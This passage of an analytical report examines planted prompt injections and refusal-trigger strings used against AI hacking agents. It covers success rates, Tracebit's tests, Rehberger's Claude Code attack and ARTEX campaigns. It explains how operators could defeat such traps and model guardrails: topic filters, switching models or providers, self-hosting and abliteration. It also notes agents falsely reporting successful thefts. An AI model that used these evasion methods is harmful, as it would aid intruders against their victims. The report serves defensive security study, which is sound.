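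These percentages depend heavily on the setting. In a coding environment, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed, VentureBeat reported in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a 7.03% success rate per attempt in coding, using a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. The higher coding rate is probably due to a better attack, not a model that is easier to hijack.

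Of these settings, coding is the closest to what a hacking agent does, so the low coding figures should worry defenders. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 figure to 2.09%, but an operator who runs the model inside ARTEX may not get those safeguards.

### Opus 5 in August

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Auto Mode that replaces permission requests to the user with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no injection succeeded (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). If the runs were independent, zero successes in 720 would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

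In August 2026 Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run his code in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The user had only asked for a summary of a website. The site blocked the agent's normal tool for fetching pages, so the agent switched to another and downloaded an archive. It declined to run the program inside and wrote its own script to read the data. But it ran that script in the downloaded folder, where one of Rehberger's files had the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded his file instead.

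Rehberger wrote, "An attack does not tell the model what to do." His trap is much closer to NebuSec's unsafe files than to Mantis. Training a model to rank its instructions wouldn't have helped against it, since it contained no instructions. Another researcher, veganmosfet, reported a 60% success rate with a related method in which the server's error messages nudged the agent toward less secure tools.

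The demonstrations are the best recent evidence that a well-defended agent can still fall for a carefully built trap. They also suggest that success depends heavily on how the trap is built. In *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, fatherlinux (2026), a blogger and product manager, describes trying to recreate Rehberger's attack from the published account, with a harmless payload. In eight attempts on Opus 5 in Auto Mode, the planted code never ran. The agent spotted the planted file every time, and in two runs it refused to download the archive.

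Eight failures in a row are unlikely to be bad luck, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail every time in only about one of every 1,500 sets of eight attempts. Either the copy was missing something that mattered or Anthropic had changed something in the meantime. fatherlinux admits to not being a security researcher, but many of the people who might plant traps on company networks aren't security researchers either.

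The agent still downloaded the archive in six of the eight runs. A download from a decoy is enough for a defender who only wants an alarm.

### Who can rehearse against whom

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the injector acts after the defence is finished. With counter-injection the order is usually reversed, because the defender writes the text first and the operator can then respond to it.

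| Who | What they can see | How often they can retry |
|---|---|---|
| Injector in Nasr and colleagues' tests | The model's output, and sometimes the defence's scores | As often as computing allows |
| Injector in *AutoDojo* | Only the number of successes | Six rounds |
| Defender with a planted text | The agent's requests | When another agent turns up |
| Operator facing a published trap | The whole trap | As often as they like |
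| Operator facing a private trap | What the agent recorded before it failed | By sending another agent |

An operator facing a published trap is in a better position than any injector in the tests. The adaptive tests are therefore no reason for a defender to rely on such a trap unchanged.

Private traps are harder to judge, because defenders can also test and revise their text on an agent beforehand. *AutoDojo* suggests that a few rounds are enough, but the text must then also work on the operator's version of the agent.

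*INFUSE* has the best measurement of how changing an agent's software affects attacks. It took attacks that had worked on agents in one simple harness, which gives the model little more than a shell, and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again.

Luck would account for some of that drop, since an attack that succeeded by chance may fail the second time even in the same harness. But it can't explain all of it, because 46.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in the original harness, and only 18.9% of those successful attacks worked again in Claude Code. GPT-4o-mini also finished only a fifth of its tasks in Claude Code, so it may often have got stuck before the injection could have any effect.

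If a defender tuned a text until it worked 28% of the time in the laboratory, as *AutoDojo* did against PIGuard, and the text kept 22.4% of that success in a different harness, it would work about 6% of the time there. This estimate is very rough because the two numbers come from different tests and older models, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

*INFUSE* is also useful because its 56 attacks are fixed, like a defender's planted text. They worked 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since the attacks worked 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Simple protections did well on a subset chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. Explicit warnings in the instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, and labelling outside text cut it by 32.5 points. The effect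 on ordinary work depended on the model. With the warnings, the share of tasks completed fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B but rose by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. With the labels, it fell by 18.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. PromptArmor's benchmark had shown hardly any benefit from delimiters, so their effect seems to vary a lot with the test.

GPT-5's failures would have been little use to the many defenders who want an injection to stop the agent. It tended to treat the planted instruction as one more part of the task, carry it out, and continue. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack. A hacking agent that behaved this way could obey the injection and still complete the break-in. These benchmarks count an injection as successful if the agent does the extra thing, which helps a defender if that action sets off an alarm or opens a connection.

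### What repetition does for each side

Low success rates matter less when either side can try many times. If each planted string works 5% of the time, about what the rough calculation gives, an agent gets past one string with probability 0.95 and past 20 independent strings with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The 20 strings therefore catch the agent about 64% of the time.

The operator also benefits from repeated attempts. If the traps stop 95% of runs, the chance that they stop all of 50 independent runs is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so at least one run gets through 92% of the time. If the 20 strings catch only 64% of runs, an operator who sends five has an 89% chance of getting at least one past them.

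All of this assumes that the outcomes are independent, and they won't be. Agents that ignore one planted instruction tend to ignore the next, and a trap that stops an agent once will probably stop the same agent again. The table shows how much this dependence can matter, with the averages held at 5% and 95%.

| Assumption | 20 strings catch the agent | At least one of 50 runs gets through |
|---|---|---|
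| Every outcome is independent | 64% | 92% |
| One agent in ten obeys half the strings and the rest obey none; on one network in ten the traps stop half the runs and elsewhere they stop all | 10% | 10% |
| Every outcome is the same | 5% | 5% |

Correlation therefore hurts the defender who relies on many strings and hurts the operator who relies on many runs.

In practice, repeated attacks succeed more often than a single attack but less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Claude Opus 4.5 fell for a single strong attack 4.7% of the time, for at least one of ten 33.6% of the time and for at least one of 100 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attacks would have been 38% and 99%. The 100 attempts were equivalent to about 21 independent ones.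 For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts were equivalent to only about eight. If a defender's strings behaved like the attacks on Opus 4.5, 20 of them would catch an agent between 34% and 63% of the time.

That is probably too hopeful, because a single agent may read all 20 strings in one visit. In the test by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, agents that noticed an injection often concluded that the whole server was a trap. Twenty strings of the same kind give an agent 20 chances to notice. A false version number, a decoy password and an unsafe file have less in common, so an agent that sees through one may still fall for another.

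The operator can break the correlation more easily by changing the model. In Tracebit's tests, 13 of 70 runs across seven models reached an objective despite the full set of traps. Astra had eight of those successes, while four models failed in all 40 of their runs. If every run had the average chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success 87% of the time. But an operator could have repeated the DeepSeek runs many times without success, or switched to Astra and probably succeeded on the first or second try.

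The 5% figure also depends on the model. If Gray Swan's attacks were independent, its results would imply that at least one of 20 would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon about 3% of the time and against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL about 98% of the time.

Correlation makes no difference to an operator who doesn't care which company they get into, because the average number of successes depends only on the average success rate. If traps stopped 95% of attempts on the 292 objectives in the campaign that Check Point examined, with one attempt at each, the operator would expect about 15 successes. Correlation matters to a company trying to keep out a particular intruder, because it affects whether that intruder's fiftieth attempt has any better chance than the first.

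An attacker who makes 50 attempts also risks setting off an alarm each time. If each run had only a 5% chance of touching a decoy, 50 independent runs would have a 92% chance of touching at least one, and in Tracebit's tests the chance per run was far higher. An operator can keep retrying only if nobody acts on the first alarm.

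## Strings that make the attacking model refuse to continue

Defences against prompt injection try to keep an agent from obeying text that its target wrote. A refusal trigger can stop an agent even if it never obeys such text, because a passage on a forbidden topic only has to set off the model developer's or provider's safeguards against misuse.

A model that ranks its instructions well may therefore help its operator little, and some training against injection may even help the defender. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions trained to resist injection. The trained versions wrongly refused harmless material more often and completed between 1.0% and 80.4% of their tasks, compared with 50.5% to 86.6% for the ordinary models. The training methods came from published research, such as SecAlign, so commercial training may not have the same drawbacks.

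### Refusals by the model and halts by the provider

Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes two separate mechanisms that can end the session. The first is inside the model. Developers train models to decline certain requests, which changes the models' weights, the numbers that determine their answers. After reading the planted passage, the model may refuse instead of giving its next command.

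The second mechanism is outside the model. A provider can run separate classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and block the content or end the conversation. An illustration in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) shows an agent on a DeepSeek model listing an account's secrets and opening the decoy. The provider then returns an error about risky content, and the run halts.

Data-instruction separation does not protect an agent from being halted by its provider, because the provider's classifier responds to the topic of a passage no matter who wrote it. It might help against a refusal by the model itself. Models can usually summarise a news report about weapons without refusing, so a model that treated all tool output as information might read the passage and carry on. Tracebit found that standard injection wording, such as urgent notes addressed to the agent, often made its strings work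 better, so some of the stops probably depended on the model taking the passage as a request.

Either kind of stop tends to last, because the planted passage stays in the agent's context. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing* quotes Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, as saying of agents, "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing".

Malware authors used refusal strings before defenders did. The security company Socket found malicious software packages containing strings meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to inspect them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues included a refusal trigger in their 2025 catalogue of traps before Tracebit used such strings for defence, although Tracebit believed it was the first to do so. Earlence Fernandes, who studies AI security at UC San Diego, also told the journalist Dan Goodin that he knew of no earlier case. Tracebit's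 contribution was to test the strings deep inside long attacks on newer models.

### Tracebit's July test

A string that makes a model refuse in a short prompt mostly fails in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore began by giving agents routine maintenance jobs in a small imitation cloud account, where they would come across candidate strings, and it discarded most of the candidates. It also mostly avoided strings about hacking, since an agent that has got far enough to find one has clearly not refused to hack.

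Tracebit then tested the best strings in a larger Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack paths. Each agent started with the keys to a weak account. Tracebit told it to act as a tester, explore everything, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. Some runs used an account with no decoys, and the others used an account that was identical except for one decoy secret containing a string. Tracebit scored 152 runs across five models.

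| Outcome, averaged over the models | No decoy | One planted string |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Which topics worked depended on the model. Passages on sensitive biology stopped the Western models, while passages in Chinese on sensitive political subjects worked best on Chinese models that the agents reached through Chinese providers. Tracebit highlights different measures for different models, so the next table can't be used to rank them.

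| Model | Measure | No decoy | One planted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

Each combination of the five models and two conditions had about 15 runs. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so the string may not be a perfect defence against Opus 4.8. But the fall from 93% to zero is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

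Most of the attacks that still succeeded were minor. An agent that happened to look elsewhere first could read some protected data or move to another account before it found the string. More serious attacks nearly always required so much exploring that the agent found the string. A company whose most sensitive data is also the easiest to find would therefore get less protection than these averages suggest.

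Tracebit also concluded that the strings affect the strongest agents most, because Opus and Gemini were the best attackers and both dropped to zero. Five models are too few to establish that. Both models come from Western companies whose safeguards respond to biology, so strict safeguards could explain the result just as well as strong hacking ability.

### What the July test left out

Every decoy secret in the test contained a string, so the test doesn't separate the string's effect from the decoy's. This is probably a small problem, because the baseline in Tracebit's October study contained ordinary decoys and nearly every agent still reached an objective.

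A bigger gap is that Tracebit didn't warn the agents about traps. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that, in an earlier Tracebit study, warning agents about possible deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. So an operator who warns an agent may make its attack less effective, even if the warning helps it avoid traps. A warned agent also can't tell whether a secret contains a trigger until it reads the secret, and by then the provider's classifier may have seen the text too.

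Tracebit tested no OpenAI models and no models stripped of their safety training. It couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Fable's safeguards blocked the hacking tasks. Anthropic gave Tracebit an exception that allowed security work with Opus. Ordinary customers wouldn't have that exception, so Anthropic's cyber safeguards might stop their Opus agents even without a planted string. Opus also ran in Claude Code while the other models ran in a different harness, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

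Tracebit ran the study itself and has added the strings to its product as an option. Help Net Security and other outlets reported the figures without repeating the experiment. Tracebit published the strings, so outsiders can check them, but operators of hacking agents can also study them.

### The defender's own agents

A refusal trigger can stop the company's own agents as well as an intruder's. Tracebit suggests choosing strings that trigger refusals in models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an agent fixing a fault will open one particular secret, while an intruder is more likely to open them all.

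That is reasonable for routine maintenance but less so after a break-in, when the company may send an agent to inspect everything. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) shows that models already refuse some of this kind of work without any planted text, including 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of requests for help securing systems. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may report that it has finished when it has failed. According to the paper, defenders' disadvantage also grows as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can choose models that don't refuse while defenders in ordinary organisations mostly can't.

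### Filtering out the topic

A reader commenting on *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) expected the technique to be "very short-lived", since attackers would see in their logs that runs had stopped and add filters. This is probably right for the published strings, because an operator can copy the list and remove exact matches with almost no effort.

Since the defender can reword the strings, the operator would need to filter by topic. This should be easier than filtering injections, because a passage about dangerous biology is out of place among database passwords. The filter would discard useful files only at targets such as a drug company or a newspaper, where genuine files cover the same subjects.

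Ready-made safety classifiers reject too much harmless text for this job. In preliminary tests for *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. A general classifier may also flag the hacking itself, so the operator would have to build or adapt one that ignores hacking and flags only the topics that providers block.

Tracebit's early tests suggest that defenders can also disguise the strings with a simple encoding. The encoded strings look meaningless to staff, but the models easily recognise and decode them, and the strings still triggered a refusal about 90% of the time. A filter that searches for words would miss them unless it also decoded the text.

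Instead of filtering, the operator could also program the harness to discard the last reply after a halt and continue from the step before. The agent would lose nothing useful if that reply contained only the decoy, but if the agent had printed every secret at once, it would lose the real ones too and have to fetch them again one by one. The operator might also lose their account if it repeatedly set off the provider's biology safeguards.

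Neither method cancels the alarm set off when the agent opened the decoy, but an alarm alone gives defenders little time. Cox reports that in the earlier study, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave the defender about eight minutes' head start. If the agent recovers from the halt within seconds, the defender has only that head start to respond.

### Changing the model or the provider

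The topics that trigger refusals differ between models, so an operator whose agent stops on one model can restart it on another, as at least one ARTEX operator has done. The operator loses little if the second model is about as good. In the July test, an operator who switched would have moved between Opus and a Chinese model, and the defender could have prepared with two decoys, one for each kind of model. But covering more models makes it harder for the defender to avoid stopping its own agents.

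Changing only the provider may be even easier. Several companies host the same open-weight models, and a host outside China has less reason to block Chinese political subjects, so an operator could keep the same model and avoid the original provider's filter. The July study didn't test switching providers, but it found that the political strings worked specifically on Chinese models served by Chinese providers. In September Tracebit said the original strings were designed to trigger providers' checks, which suggests that the provider mattered a great deal. Operators who use closed models such as Opus have less choice of provider because they can't move the weights to another host.

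Moving to open-weight models could leave an agent more exposed to other traps. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to injection than closed ones. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models with injections and jailbreaks, and attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time. These results are less relevant to a defender because jailbreaks make a model do harmful things, which the agent's operator already wants.

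### Running the model on the operator's own hardware

Schneier pointed out that refusal triggers work only on agents that have guardrails, and he expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as more people run models locally. Running an open-weight model locally removes the provider's classifiers but not the refusals the model learned in training.

The expense of running a model depends on its size. Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a high-end laptop. It took 21 minutes to produce one drawing at its default setting, which makes it reason at great length. An agent that needs hundreds of steps would be very slow at that pace, although a lower reasoning setting would help.

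GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 runs in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and has an interest in presenting their models as dangerous, but it gave its own model the same test. An operator who moved to GLM-5.3 would apparently lose little hacking ability.

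The model's weights alone need 306 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Tom's Hardware estimates that running it well takes eight high-end Nvidia processors. These would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. The site estimates that generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422, and suggests that the expense may be the biggest obstacle for attackers.

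That estimate probably makes self-hosting look too expensive. It assumes the whole cluster produces 100 tokens a second, but such a cluster can normally serve many agents at once. At $30 an hour, renting the cluster for a three-hour intrusion, like one Microsoft described, would cost about $90. A criminal group that expects a ransom could afford much more, while someone who uses a cheap hosted model to break into random small sites might not bother with self-hosting.

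### Removing the refusals from the model

The remaining protection is the model's learned tendency to refuse. People who have a model's weights can reduce this tendency by abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) found that the method also works when the model acts as an agent, and reported that the sharing site Hugging Face then had 771 models labelled as abliterated.

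Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 for its report, meaning it removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, according to Tom's Hardware. The abliterated model refused only 6% of harmful requests, and an abliterated version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. Abliterating the Flash version took 2,200 hours of processor time, worth about $4,400. Most operators would pay nothing, because they can download a model that someone else has abliterated.

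Removing a model's refusals may also make it less capable. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls the process uncertain for the largest models and says it often degrades their performance. In September, Tracebit compared Qwen3.8-27B with builds whose refusals had been removed by a group called Blackfrost AI. The original reached administrator access in 20.5% of runs, and the modified builds did so in 2.3%. The modified builds took an average of 28.4 and 29.9 minutes to reach their first critical action, compared with 13.5 minutes for the original.

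There were 82 runs, so the percentages fit eight successes in 39 runs for the original and one in 43 for the stripped builds. If the two were equally capable, a gap that large would appear by chance only about one time in 100. Something about the stripped builds probably made them worse, but it may not have been the abliteration. Blackfrost's release also has built-in instructions telling the model never to refuse and to treat the operator as its only authority. Tracebit acknowledges that it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone.

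Other stripped models can still hack. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar describes pointing about 100 agents at his own online accounts in September. They ran for five hours on rented processors, using stripped versions of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash from Hugging Face. The agents got into three accounts through software flaws in his old side projects and two by guessing passwords, but they didn't get into his email, password manager or bank. He had no unmodified models to compare them with, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ability the models lost when they were stripped. It does show that one person can run a large group of stripped agents over a weekend.

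### Stopping a model that doesn't refuse

Abliteration, which removes a model's learned refusals, should defeat triggers that rely on them, but no test has yet shown this. In September, Tracebit tried its July strings on Qwen, and both the unmodified and abliterated versions continued. The test therefore doesn't show whether abliteration defeats the triggers, but it does show that they can fail against an unmodified open-weight model.

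Tracebit then planted a forged instruction telling the agent to halt instead, which stopped both versions in initial tests. This counter-injection works only if the agent obeys it, so it might be defeated by the filters, labels and training that do little against a halt imposed by the model's provider. The unmodified Qwen also reached administrator access in only about a fifth of its runs, so the forged instruction has not yet been shown to stop a strong attacker.

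Stripped models might be easier to command than ordinary ones. Another reader of Schneier's post predicted this in August, reasoning that a model without guardrails could be turned against its operator. Blackfrost's instructions could make a model even easier to command, since a model told never to refuse its operator may also obey text that successfully poses as the operator. Tracebit's result is consistent with that idea but doesn't favor it over the alternative, because the original Qwen also stopped.

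## What operators of attacking agents are known to have done

Filters, labels and resistant models weaken a defender's traps only if operators use them. Outsiders rarely see operators at work, so the evidence comes from decoys that attracted attacking agents, control consoles that operators left open to the internet, and reports on break-ins.

### Counting agents with decoys

In January 2025, Palisade Research described an early attempt to count attacking agents on the open internet. It modified Cowrie, a standard decoy that imitates a poorly protected server, to include prompt injections in the server's replies. Ordinary bots follow scripts and ignore such text, but a human intruder might read it and do what it says, so Palisade also timed the answers. In its own trials, AI agents often replied within about 1.5 seconds, while people usually took noticeably longer.

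In about three months the servers recorded 7,584,034 attempts, though another passage in the same post gives the total as more than eight million. Seven sessions passed only the injection test, which made them possible AI agents, and one passed both tests. Palisade estimated that AI agents made up about 0.0001% of attacks.

The share of attackers who used agents was probably higher than the share of attempts made by agents, because one simple bot can make thousands of attempts. The method also detects only agents that obey planted text. Agents hardened to ignore that text would have looked like scripts, so the count would have missed them.

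Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. The closest later source is MadPot, Amazon's network of tens of thousands of decoys. In December 2026 Amazon reported that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software had risen from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). These figures count attacks on AI software regardless of whether people, scripts or agents carried them out.

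Amazon also described a session with a decoy that posed as a connector giving AI systems access to tools. The visitor read the list of tools and within 348 milliseconds picked the one that handed out fake cloud credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It scheduled tasks to keep its access, mapped the fake storage and accounts, and tried five ways of getting the data out. Amazon had moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. The agent evidently wasn't wary of decoy credentials, but Clubic mentions no planted instructions, so the session doesn't show whether the operator had hardened it against injection.

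### How closely operators supervise

The best evidence of how an operator behaves comes from ten exposed databases that Check Point examined. For about two weeks in October 2026, an operator used two ARTEX consoles to attack ten unofficial services that sign iPhone apps, looking for certificates to resell. According to IT-Online, the operator mostly asked "What's the progress?" and "Which one is closest to the goal?"

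The agents answered those questions themselves, which a trap could exploit. Mantis's tarpit makes the goal look close to an agent caught in it, so that agent might well report that it is closer to the goal than the others, giving the operator a reason to let it continue.

The operator couldn't have read along either, because the agents processed about 36 billion tokens. Even if 99% of that was text the models reread at each step, the rest would take a person roughly nine years of full-time work to read. Protection against traps in a campaign of this size therefore has to be automatic.

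Such a check would also be affordable. Check Point estimated that the models cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices. If the operator had added MELON, which runs an agent a second time with its task hidden, and token use had risen 2.13-fold as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the extra cost would have been about $800 to $1,700. The operator might still have thought this poor value, since only three of the more than 300 stolen certificates turned out to be usable.

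A second campaign targeted 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. The agents worked for about five days after the initial order and collected more than 190,000 sets of login data, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). A test of a sample suggested that about 3.3% of them, or roughly 6,000, still worked.

Some operators carry out some of the attacks themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek through a framework called Hermes Agent and directed it over Telegram. The agent found targets, gathered exploit tools and started attacks on its own, but the attacks with a confirmed effect were ones the attacker carried out by hand. Someone who works this way could notice that a lead looks staged before acting on it personally.

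### Which models they choose

The FBI said in a November notice that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. It attributed the dominance of the DeepSeek Flash family to capability, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. ARTEX makes it easy for operators to present their attacks to the model as authorised tests.

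In Check Point's databases, DeepSeek Flash models appeared most often, and three of the ten installations also had American models configured. Only Claude Opus 5.5's guardrails triggered, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The other American models may have done the work without triggering guardrails, or the operators may never have used them.

Check Point researcher Shykevich had described the same habit to Defense One (2026) in July. He said hackers tend to try American models first because they think the answers are better, and turn to Chinese ones when the guardrails get in the way. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who switched from a guarded model to an uncensored version, which did the task without question. In most cases Talos saw, though, the guardrails failed as soon as the attacker claimed to have permission.

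Operators also mix models. The attacker behind the thefts from South Korean banks used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model for ARTEX and also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found 43 ARTEX servers that also ran software for routing requests to language models or reselling access to them. An operator with this kind of software can switch models quickly after a refusal, and could also filter everything the agents send to a model, though Censys doesn't report that anyone does.

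None of these accounts mentions resistance to prompt injection as a reason for choosing a model.

### Whether those models are easier to hijack

An operator who switches from Opus to a Chinese model probably gets an agent that is easier to hijack, but how much easier depends on the model. On Gray Swan's tracker, at least one of 15 attacks compromised Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time. On Anthropic's similar test, the figure for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%.

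A defender may get only one attempt. If the 15 attempts were independent, a single injection would work on Kimi about 6.7% of the time. Repeated attempts on one model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true rate is probably higher, though it can't exceed 64.7%. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.13% to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the two tests used attacks of similar strength, a single injection would work at least three times as often on Kimi as on Opus 5.

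DeepSeek's models may be harder to hijack than Kimi. In the *AutoDojo* tests, standard injections worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro in fewer than 10% of cases even without a defence. But operators favour the cheaper Flash models, and no published test seems to measure how well those resist injection on their own.

The closest evidence is the eight direct injections that failed against ARTEX in NebuSec's experiment. @IT doesn't report how the eight were split between a DeepSeek Flash model and GPT-5.6 Sol. If four ran on DeepSeek, their failure would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 60% on that model.

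A model's willingness to carry out its operator's harmful requests is separate from its vulnerability to hijacking by strangers. A developer could train a model to obey its operator in everything and ignore everyone else, which would suit a criminal well. For now the two traits seem to go together, since open-weight models generally did worse in Gray Swan's comparison.

Misleading an agent with false facts seems to follow the same pattern. In Tracebit's October test, the full set of traps stopped DeepSeek and Kimi in every run but Opus only in most. Guardrails on the leading models may therefore help defenders who plant traps, even when the guardrails only send the operator to another model.

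When operators leave a provider, however, defenders lose that provider's ability to monitor them and close their accounts. Microsoft warned that the ARTEX framework accepts almost any model, so no single provider's controls limit it and no single company's monitoring can reveal all its activity, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

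### Signs of hardening

No public incident report, leaked operator prompt or description of an ARTEX variant appears to show anyone deliberately hardening an agent against counter-injection.

Amazon captured prompts that operators gave their agents in a campaign that stole keys for AI models. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the operators told the agents in what order to attack countries and to favour companies' live sites over hobby projects. The agents also had to rate each stolen login by whether it was valid and how much access it gave, and to avoid government domains and targets in mainland China. Cybernews mentions no order about text planted by a target.

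Defenders might use the ban on Chinese and government targets to build a trap that contains no instructions. An agent that believed it was inside a government network in mainland China would be under orders from its own operator to leave. The operator could counter this by checking addresses with ordinary code instead of relying on the model's judgment.

Amazon got these records because some of its decoys imitated services that provide access to language models, and the agents sent them requests containing the agents' operating memory. The campaign pooled stolen access and used it to power its own agents, so it probably ran some of them through the decoys by mistake. A defender running such a decoy would be in a far stronger position than the designers of Mantis were, because the defender could read the agent's instructions and write replies that the agent would take to be from its own model.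 A filter on tool output wouldn't stop those replies. Cybernews doesn't report that Amazon sent misleading replies. An operator can avoid the problem by using only model services they trust.

The many copies of ARTEX provide little more evidence. Arctic Wolf, a security company, studied attacks that used AntiFox, a variant of ARTEX 0.1.1. The attackers ran it on rented Alibaba Cloud servers, searched compromised systems for passwords and used stolen credentials to explore Amazon cloud accounts. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* mentions no protection against planted text, but a news report could easily omit it, since the simplest form is one sentence in a prompt.

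The closest thing to hardening in these cases is that agents check what they steal. In the certificate campaign, they checked each certificate's password, private key, expiry date and status with Apple, and rejected nearly all the certificates. A fake certificate won't fool an agent that does this for long, but these checks don't protect it against decoy credentials.

Operators adapt when they can see a problem. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft observed that they change their network addresses and the labels their software sends to websites, which gets them past simple blocking. When Opus 5.5 blocked commands, the operator switched models. But in the cryptocurrency campaign that earned nothing, agents several times wrongly told the operator that a theft had succeeded. Spider's Web reports that when the first attempts brought in no money, the operator let the agents look for more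 victims. Nothing suggests that this operator worked out why the thefts had failed.

If that pattern holds, operators will respond first to traps that stop an agent outright, because a halted run is obvious in the logs. An agent misled by a false version number or stuck in an endless folder still looks busy, so an operator who asks only about progress may never find out.

Operators also had little reason to prepare for traps. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, the month Tracebit published its refusal triggers, and NebuSec put ArtexPot online in mid-November. Most of the campaigns described here ran in October, when few agents had probably met a trap designed for them. Operators may have left their agents unhardened only because they hadn't yet lost much to traps.

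### Why exposed consoles over-represent careless operators

Much of this evidence comes from prompts and databases that became public by mistake. Researchers have been able to examine only a few ARTEX installations, as the table shows.

| What researchers counted | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that host or once hosted an ARTEX console | 2,557 | Check Point |
| Live consoles reachable from the internet | 1,608 | Check Point |
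| Live consoles reachable from the internet | 1,465 | Censys |
| Consoles outside two large blocks of identical hosting | about 815 | Censys |
| Consoles on servers that also run another attack tool | 155 | Censys |
| Servers with publicly readable file directories | 32 | Censys |
| Installations with a fully exposed database | 10 | Check Point |

These counts don't show how many installations belong to criminals. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes this point about the larger totals, and Censys says some console users may be authorised testers. The ten databases come from 0.6% of the live consoles that Check Point found, and from an even smaller share of all installations, because many are on private networks.

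ARTEX works without a public console. An operator who exposes one and leaves the database open has skipped basic security precautions, and is unlikely to have taken the less familiar one of protecting the agent from text on the target. The attacker who robbed the South Korean banks also left prompts and session histories in open directories, which helped CrowdStrike find the operation.

Ten exposed databases with no sign of hardening would be weak evidence that hardening is rare if operators who harden their agents are also much less likely to expose their databases. For example, if 30% of operators harden their agents and are a tenth as likely as the others to leave their databases open, hardened agents would make up only about 4% of exposed installations, and a sample of ten would contain none about 66% of the time. The 30% and the tenfold difference are invented, but the conclusion holds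 for many other plausible values.

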